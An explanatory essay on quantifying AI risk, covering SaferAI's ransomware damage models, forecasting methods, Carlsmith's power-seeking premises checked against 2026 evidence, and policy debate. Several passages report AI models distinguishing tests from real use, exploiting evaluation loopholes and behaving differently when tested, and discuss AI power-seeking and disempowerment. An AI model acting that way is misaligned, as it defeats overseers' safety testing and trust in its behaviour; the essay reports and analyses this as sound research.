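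Much of the baseline estimate for ransomware against small companies can come from data. The team assumed 10 criminal groups of about 10 people, with each group making 200 attempts a year and succeeding 6.4% of the time, which gives 128 successful attacks. Each attack costs the victim about $815,000, including $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000 (30% of victims pay $550,000 and the rest pay nothing). Total losses are about $104 million a year. The paper gives $102 million because it rounds the cost per attack to $0.8 million.

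They then checked whether this was plausible. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, leaving its members perhaps $150,000 each after costs. If every criminal in the business earned at that rate, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment this way.

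The data are still poor. Murray and colleagues derived the $550,000 payment from a survey that put the average for companies of this size at $106,000. They assumed that average was a median and scaled it up to a mean using the previous year's ratio of mean to median ransom demands. If $106,000 was already the mean, total damage falls by about 16%. The recovery cost matters more, since using the same survey's figure from a year earlier, $1.5 million for roughly comparable companies, would double the total. Attackers don't publish their failures and victims often conceal their losses, so the probabilities for individual tactics rest largely on the team's interpretation of scattered statistics, with one expert reviewing each model.

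Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 estimates and notes that security vendors have a commercial incentive to publish high ones.

### From benchmark scores to damage

Murray and colleagues estimated what AI adds by linking each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. They looked at more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could do. In late 2025 the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

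Some of the links between benchmarks and risk estimates are weak. For example, the paper ties the chance that a victim pays a ransom to Cybench, because Cybench has cryptography tasks and better encryption might strengthen the criminals' position. The paper concedes that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached then judged what a given score would mean for real attacks. For each factor and task, they estimated how likely a specific attacker was to succeed at one step against a specific target, with an AI that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

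The scenario of ransomware against small companies required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. It cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, so people estimated AI's effect only for this scenario. For the other eight, the team prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

Finally, the team put everything into a Bayesian network, in which arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the factors and from the factors to the damage. The user sets the scores, and the software runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes every factor from the same expert, which avoids the shuffling of answers that distorted Bates's result.

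### What the models found

The paper lists in full the language model's estimates for ransomware against small companies. The first five rows below use the model's most likely value for each factor, and the last two come from the simulation.

| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
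| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Most likely total in the simulation | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| Middle 90% of totals | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

When every scenario is calculated as a product of best guesses, late-2025 AI multiplies the damage by about 2.5 and AI that solves both benchmarks multiplies it by about 5.7. The most likely total in the simulation with late-2025 AI is almost the same as the baseline, but the two figures are calculated differently. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the simulated figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a long tail of high values. The uncertainty is far larger than either effect, since the top of the 90% range for late-2025 AI is about 200 times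 the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The human experts expected AI to do much more damage than the language model predicted. The model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. In some cases, the model's estimates of the total increase were less than a tenth of the experts'.

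The experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models indicate that late-2025 AI increases the damage. They indicate a decrease for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. The language model's stated reason was that unreliable AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the decrease comes from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the software calculates the mean as

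(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. This can lower the expected damage even when the model's most likely value rises to reflect AI's help to attackers. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 2 but could be anywhere from 0 to 20, which gives a mean of about 4.7. If the model's estimate with AI has a most likely value of 2.5 and a range of only 1 to 5, the mean falls to about 2.7.

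The models can also be used to estimate how much each factor contributes to an increase in risk. Because the factors multiply, the team measured each one's contribution by the logarithm of its growth. On the most likely values in the table, the probability of success accounts for 59% of the increase with late-2025 AI, the number of criminal groups for 20%, damage per attack for 13% and the number of attempts for 8%. The paper uses means instead, which gives different percentages. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the share from the number of criminal groups rises to 33%. No single factor dominated in all nine scenarios.

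The human experts' answers described in more detail where attacks fail. Without AI, gaining greater access rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but with late-2025 AI the order reversed. A company deciding which defence to improve could use that information even if the estimated dollar total were badly wrong. Estimated total damage depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, perhaps because experts learn more from how an AI performs on real software flaws than on puzzles.

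Several assumptions could change the totals substantially. The models hold defences constant while attackers improve, on the grounds that attackers adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that the factors are independent. They rely on experts to account mentally for rare but enormous losses, which people do badly. Most importantly, SaferAI had not compared the models' results with records of real incidents. This is possible in principle, since a prediction that damage will rise tenfold would look wrong if recorded losses stayed flat.

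### Asking for the total instead

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, whom SaferAI's Jakub Krys addressed as Fabien, doubted that the detailed questions were worth asking. Fabien guessed that SaferAI would get better estimates by giving experts a full description of an AI system and asking how much damage it would cause per year, since they might know much about the system that its benchmark scores don't reveal. Fabien was happy for the experts to build their own models and explain their reasoning, but didn't think anyone learned much by multiplying probabilities for each attacker, technique and target.

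The product also leaves out effects that could completely change the answer. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may attempt it. If companies lose enough money, they will spend more on defence. Criminals may run out of easy targets, governments may intervene, and defenders may use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates the total directly can take these effects into account.

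In the table, late-2025 AI raises the probability of success from 6.4% to 11%. If higher profits tripled the number of attempts, the damage would triple. If companies improved their defences enough to bring the probability back to 6.4%, more than half of AI's contribution would disappear. Either change would matter more than correcting the 11% to 10% or 12%. The model excludes improved defences by assumption, but it can include some of the increase in attempts, because its experts estimate the number of attackers and attempts at each level of AI and can allow for higher profits.

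Krys agreed that the models' static nature was probably their biggest drawback. SaferAI didn't know how things would change after the first attack of a given kind, and a single number of attempts per attacker didn't capture such changes well. He also saw the models' link to only two benchmarks as a major limitation. On independence, he said SaferAI could use copulas, mathematical functions that describe how variables depend on each other. Experts would then have to estimate the strength of that dependence, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

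Wrongly assuming independence may be a smaller problem than leaving out an important factor. Suppose there are equally likely to be 1,000 or 3,000 successful attacks a year, each costing either $0.5 million or $1.5 million with equal probability. If the number and cost are unrelated, the average damage is $2 billion a year. If the higher number always comes with the higher cost, it is $2.5 billion, a quarter more. Leaving out a reaction that doubles or halves the number of attacks is a much larger mistake. Fabien similarly argued that the most important thing is for a model to include every consideration that could greatly change the answer.

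Krys defended the narrow questions, saying that experts in the workshops had found them easier to think about and had agreed on them more readily. People interpret even narrow questions differently, and he worried that experts asked for the total risk would each imagine a different scenario. A total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, which defenders and designers of AI tests need to know.

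Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about the parts but not about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, which the organisers have already decided for them. For example, suppose two experts accept every figure in the late-2025 column, but one puts the real damage at $100 million because they expect companies to react, while the other puts it at $1 billion because they expect a rush of new criminals. Their inputs would both produce the model's estimate of $258 million, so they would appear to agree completely.

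This is a strong objection to treating narrow agreement as evidence for the total, but it has less force against this study, because the nine experts often disagreed about the parts too. Their estimates varied widely, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some also disputed the model itself, telling the team that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating.

Krys replied that people can disagree about a total because they have different scenarios in mind, and that narrow questions help separate this from real disagreement about the numbers. He conceded that varied interpretations might help, as they do when a crowd's errors cancel out, but SaferAI hadn't tested this.

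GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* shows how estimates of the total can be useful. Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Respondents considered a world in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, which are tools that take advantage of software flaws. Their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates can account for reactions by defenders and governments. But respondents disagreed about which policies for releasing and safeguarding AI models would best reduce the risk, and estimates of the total give little help in choosing between them.

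### When splitting a question improves the answer

Krys cited *Uncertain Judgments*, a textbook on probability elicitation. The book cites studies by O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates than a single question about the whole. Krys noted that these studies were old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. He was also unsure whether the gain from easier questions would remain once the answers were combined.

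Whether splitting a question into parts improves the estimate depends on how wrong a direct answer would be and whether the errors in the parts are independent. Suppose the estimate is the product of four numbers, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. (On a logarithmic scale, independent errors grow with the square root of how many numbers are multiplied. The square root of four is two, so the error is 2².) Splitting the question then helps only if a direct answer would be wrong by more than a factor of four. If all four errors go in the same direction, for example because everyone overestimates AI, the product is wrong by a factor of 16, and a direct answer will probably be more accurate.

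Experiments on estimating quantities fit this reasoning. *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), by Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong, tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately when they split it into parts that are multiplied together. The experiments on partition dependence, by contrast, showed mainly that the wording of a question can shift the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Splitting again helped when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, but otherwise often made the estimates worse.

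By that standard, annual ransomware damage is a reasonable candidate for splitting. It runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, and few people can judge whether the right figure is $50 million or $5 billion. They can probably estimate the number of criminal groups and the cost of one attack more accurately. The case is weaker for the probability that an attacker succeeds at one tactic, which is not extreme and not obviously easier to judge than the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

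However, these experiments can't settle Fabien's main complaint. When someone splits a known quantity into, say, the number of users and the amount each one uses, the parts multiply to the whole by definition, so only the estimates can be wrong. But splitting future damage into today's attackers, attempts and defences can leave something out, and getting better answers to the narrow questions or asking more experts won't correct that.

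SaferAI hopes to test the two approaches by asking experts to estimate both the parts and the total, then using the total to find where the model is unrealistic. Krys said that SaferAI had lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. Such a comparison could reveal a gap like the one in Kokotajlo's review of Carlsmith's report, though the gap alone wouldn't show which figure was right. For cyberattacks, losses in later years could show which method came closer. Fabien suggested something like a compromise, in which experts would use data on the narrow questions as evidence but make the final estimate themselves.

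### Where the measurements run out

SaferAI designed its method to cover biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but excluded more diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. After the cyber models, it began work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where there is much less data for estimating a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on their baseline probability. If there had been none for 30 years, for instance, an annual probability above 10% would be hard to believe, because at 10% the chance of going 30 years without an attack is only 4%. But that limit applies to the years before attackers had capable AI, and the model is meant to estimate how much AI changes the risk.

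Loss of control has hardly any baseline. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty in cybersecurity. If nobody has ever attempted some kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by an estimate of AI's effect won't give a useful answer. They would have to invent the absolute numbers, and they think entirely new kinds of attack require a different approach. Jackson and colleagues raised the same problem for general-purpose AI as a whole.

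*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* still lists loss of control as a later application of the method. But in his replies to Fabien, Krys agreed that loss of control is very different from nuclear safety and said SaferAI was pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

The size of the losses is another obstacle. Even with AI that solves both benchmarks, the top of the language model's 90% range for ransomware against small companies is $2.9 billion, about a 340th of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's damage premise. Adding up the nine scenarios wouldn't reliably close the gap, because they cover only part of cybercrime and Murray and colleagues often had to narrow them to make them easier to estimate. A trillion-dollar disaster would lie in the extreme tail of the distribution, which the experts' ranges describe least well, or in a scenario that isn't among the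 nine.

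## How the estimates compare with events since 2021

Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers events up to 2070, so nobody can yet check it against outcomes. His first two premises, that people can build APS systems and that they have strong incentives to do so, are easier to test. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

### The APS definition, clause by clause

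Current systems clearly meet Carlsmith's agentic planning clause, which doesn't require a system to have permanent goals or to act without being given a task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Strategic awareness requires a system to understand what having power would achieve and to use that understanding when it plans. Leading language models can discuss power fluently, but whether they use that understanding in planning is harder to establish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, noted that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. These models are using knowledge of their own situation. Raising a test score is very different from planning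 to gain power, but the definition doesn't require such plans, so this clause is probably met.

Advanced capability is the clause in doubt. It requires a system to outperform the best humans at tasks that give real power and to come close to automating those tasks fully. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. An AI's "time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people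 METR tested.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, working on unfamiliar projects, so the comparison is not with the best humans. The tasks have answers that a computer can check, and results are weaker on tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although within a year newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing them.

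Whether the clause is met therefore depends on how one divides the work into tasks. AI may already qualify if improving code whose performance a computer can measure counts as a separate task. If the task is scientific research as a whole, it also includes choosing what to study and which results to pursue, which OpenAI says its people still do.

### Benchmarks and real work

AI does less well on the work that companies give it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group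 Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

The gap is larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Extrapolations based on METR's chart gave lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam's figures imply internal lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. One objection is that some tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect system will never reach 80%.

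METR's measurements are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases with task length between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

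These disputes matter a lot for forecasts of 2027, but much less for Carlsmith's first premise, whose deadline is 2070. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. AI would close it in a year and a half at METR's pace, or in five years if real-world horizons doubled only once a year. Someone who thinks no current system meets the first premise's criteria can still give that premise a probability well above 65%.

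### Incentives and the acceleration of AI research

Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect strong incentives to build AI agents: they are useful, they may be the most efficient way to get valuable work done, and planning and awareness may emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. Agents' usefulness is now plain. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Specialised tools could still take over much of the economy, as Carlsmith thought possible, but companies are already spending heavily to build more capable agents.

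They have a further incentive if agents speed up the development of better agents. METR examined whether this was happening at the AI company Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason they are still improving at that pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

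Cotra uses the doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Overall progress also depends on the computing power used for training, so if better algorithms account for the whole speed-up, algorithmic progress must have become two to three times as fast. If algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of 12.

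The estimate is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. A 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress implies 6.3 times the labour under equal weights, but only 3.7 times if labour has a weight of 70%. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

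### Granting the first two premises

Treating Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keeping his other four values from 2021 gives 9.9%, nearly double his original estimate. The remaining doubts about the APS definition hardly affect the result, since putting each of those two premises at 95% gives 8.9%.

This calculation is not a proper update, however. The last four values assumed that APS systems would arrive at some time before 2070, so they averaged over early and late arrivals. Learning that the systems came early should change those values too. The table shows how, with invented numbers that match the 9.9%:

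| When APS systems arrive | Probability, if they arrive by 2070 | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% | 25% | 2.5 points |
| 2030 to 2050 | 40% | 11% | 4.4 points |
| 2050 to 2070 | 50% | 6% | 3.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 9.9 points |

Someone with these beliefs who learns that APS systems have arrived before 2030 should put the risk at 25%, not 9.9%. The risk is higher if the systems arrive early because researchers have had less time to work on alignment.

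Early arrival also leaves more years in which something can go wrong. Suppose the 65% for trillion-dollar damage assumed that APS systems would exist for an average of 20 years before 2070. If the chance of such damage is the same every year, 44 years of APS systems would raise the 65% to 90% and the total to 13.7%.

Other effects of early arrival could lower the risk. Researchers can study real systems instead of imagined ones, and Carlsmith noted that timing affects how much present systems can reveal about future risks. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment, in which case far more safety research might be done each year than before. People would also have more time to learn from failures, so the yearly chance of damage might fall. A reader who gives these considerations enough weight could arrive at an estimate below 9.9%.

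### Alignment and deployment

Recent evidence on the alignment premise is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models that recognise a test may behave differently in it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of new models have a dangerous flaw, and that a test catches 80% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. A model that passes then has a 5% chance of being flawed. If the test caught only 40% of the flawed models because they behaved differently in it, that chance would rise to about 14%.

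But companies do sometimes act on what they find. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, although most such measures remain voluntary. These steps mainly address human misuse of AI, so they bear only indirectly on whether AI systems will seek power.

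In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model after alignment tests. The case suggests that making a model more capable doesn't reliably make it aligned, which supports the alignment premise. But that premise also requires misaligned systems to look attractive enough to deploy, and this one did not, at least to OpenAI. The decision also counts against the damage premise, because a shelved model can't do much damage through deployment. How far the case generalises depends on whether other companies would have made the same choice and on how many flawed models pass such tests.

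None of this justifies a precise new value for either premise. A reader who raised the alignment premise from 40% to 50% because of the problems with testing, and lowered the damage premise from 65% to 55% because companies had shown some restraint, would get a total of 10.5% with the first two premises granted. That is close to the earlier 9.9% because the two changes nearly cancel out.

### How well people forecast AI in the short range

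Only a few forecasts have come due so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". The most useful resolved forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI held in 2022 for superforecasters and specialists.

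FRI later checked the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned AI's performance in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
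| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and FRI found no clear relationship between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of existential risk.

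The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem. The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they may count as only one piece of evidence, favouring the specialists by perhaps 3 to 1.

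The surprise also concerns AI's capabilities, and the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises were already more confident about those than he was. Mathematics benchmarks don't test their doubts about damage and permanent disempowerment. Their errors are a good reason to distrust their dates for future capabilities, but only weakly support replacing their 5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40%.

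Even a single forecast can be hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, but METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime, so the match may be partly luck.

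### Tying a distant outcome to nearer questions

A conditional tree is meant to let forecasters update a long-range estimate as they observe events. The forecaster starts with a distant outcome, chooses a question that bears on it and will be settled sooner, and estimates the outcome's probability given each possible answer. Further questions can then branch from the first.

Take a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 10%. The nearer question is whether, by 2030, a deployed AI system will seek power in ways its designers did not intend and cause more than $1 billion of damage. With invented numbers, suppose the forecaster gives this incident a 20% chance and would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and 7.5% if it didn't. The two cases have to average to the current estimate:

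0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.10

If the incident happens, the forecaster should double the estimate, and if 2030 passes without one, should lower it to 7.5%.

The next level of the tree might cover whether governments respond. Suppose that after an incident there is a 50% chance of strong new controls, and that the risk is 10% with them and 30% without them. The incident still raises the estimate to 20%, but controls would bring it back to the original 10%. This makes the disagreement about warning shots explicit, since someone who expects governments to ignore the incident would put the risk much nearer 30%.

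Writing down the branches can also change the original estimate. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of an expert who first puts an outcome at 10%, then considers a related question and finds that the answers imply 13%. The same post measures how useful a question is by its mutual information with the outcome, which is the average reduction in uncertainty from learning the answer:

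*I*(*U*; *C*) = *H*(*U*) − [P(*C*)*H*(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*)*H*(*U* given not *C*)]

Here *U* is the distant outcome, *C* is the nearer event and *H* measures uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability *p*, *H* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 when the outcome is certain. In the example, *H*(*U*) is 0.469 bits, and learning whether the billion-dollar incident happens removes 0.017 bits of that on average, or about 4%.

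A milestone that everyone expects reduces uncertainty even less. The forecaster might be 95% sure that time horizons will pass a certain length by 2030, and put the risk at 10.4% if they do and 2.4% if they don't. Learning the answer would then remove only about a fifth as much uncertainty as the incident does. Rapid progress on benchmarks can therefore dominate the news but barely change the estimate of catastrophe made by a careful person who expected it.

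FRI built such trees from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities needed to judge how informative the questions were about human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a very small trial at a 2023 conference in which people judged questions from a specially trained language model more informative on average than those the participants had written.

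These results measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether the nearer events predict catastrophe. FRI's project with sceptical and concerned participants also found that the answers to even the best questions due by 2030 would probably close only a small part of the gap between the groups. Each side could see most of the near-term events it expected and still disagree about what comes later.

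Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should lead people to reconsider, such as an AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help. If two working weeks are 80 hours, METR's 27-hour horizon is about 1.6 doublings short, or roughly six months at the current pace. The 12-minute horizon implied by Naam's figures for OpenAI is nearly nine doublings short. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success on checkable tasks and the 12-minute figure is for 80% success on a company's own work, so such a trigger also has to specify the tasks and the success rate.

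## Whether such probabilities should guide policy

A government that acted on one of these estimates would have to justify the estimate to the people its policy burdened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can do this yet. They object to using a number that reasonable people can reject to justify limits on people's freedom, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to forecasting extinction as research.

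### Past cases, theory and judgment

People can defend a probability by counting similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of comparable drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparison cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

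A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a comparison between computers and the human brain, which rests on much less well-supported assumptions and does not cover loss of control.

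The remaining basis for such probabilities is personal judgment. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, after months of trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from almost zero to 1%. Some of their written explanations described an AI that cools the planet so that computers run faster and kills everyone by accident, while others described one that looks for resources in space and leaves people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but it doesn't make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

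### Measuring skill at rare events

People may still trust a forecaster who has a good record but can't explain a number, though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can hardly show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

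Those numbers are so large because the test gives the two forecasters different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, and a little over 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Large exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are accurate, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will.

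Skill at forecasting rare events can be measured in a field that has many of them, but AI extinction may not resemble any such field. Someone who is good at estimating the risk of plane crashes may have no special insight into it. FRI found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of existential risk, which gives little help in choosing whom to trust.

### Numbers, words and decisions

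Carlsmith prefers rough numbers to vague words, which hide the same guesses, and the philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view. In a footnote to its form for Carlsmith's reviewers, Open Philanthropy explained what such a number means. If you think it less than 10% likely that Kanye West will be the next president, you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die shows a 1 than win it when he takes office. (The definition is awkward for extinction, since nobody could collect.)

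Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers are as easy to misread as words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower. But her number exposed the disagreement, because if she had said only that the risk was small, they might have thought she agreed with them.

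Decisions also imply probabilities. A government that rejects a cheap measure against the risk acts as if the risk were tiny or the measure useless. The choice shows only which side of some threshold the government's view falls on, and that view may be badly informed. But officials who refuse to give a number are still making the judgment when they decide.

Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also defended using probabilities for rare events in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. According to a summary under the piece, probabilities also make it possible to track who forecasts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of progress too, provided the questions are meaningful. They criticise a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters put the probability at 96%, but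 the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is their policy advice. They give reasons why estimates of extinction risk might be too high, such as worried people being more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They leave out reasons why estimates might be too low because, they say, people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. One commenter asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

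Another commenter argued that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and that they couldn't learn this from better forecasting alone. One can estimate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building products people want. Carlsmith's 5% estimate already includes his guesses about how hard people will try to prevent a catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much any particular law would change the risk.

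### Thorstad's attack on the middle premises

David Thorstad, the reviewer who put the risk at 0.00002%, thinks the arguments behind the numbers are too thin. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks Carlsmith's alignment premise and the premise that some misaligned systems will seek power and do great damage. Both draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

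- power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals;
- a wide range of agents would therefore seek power;
- they would seek so much that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

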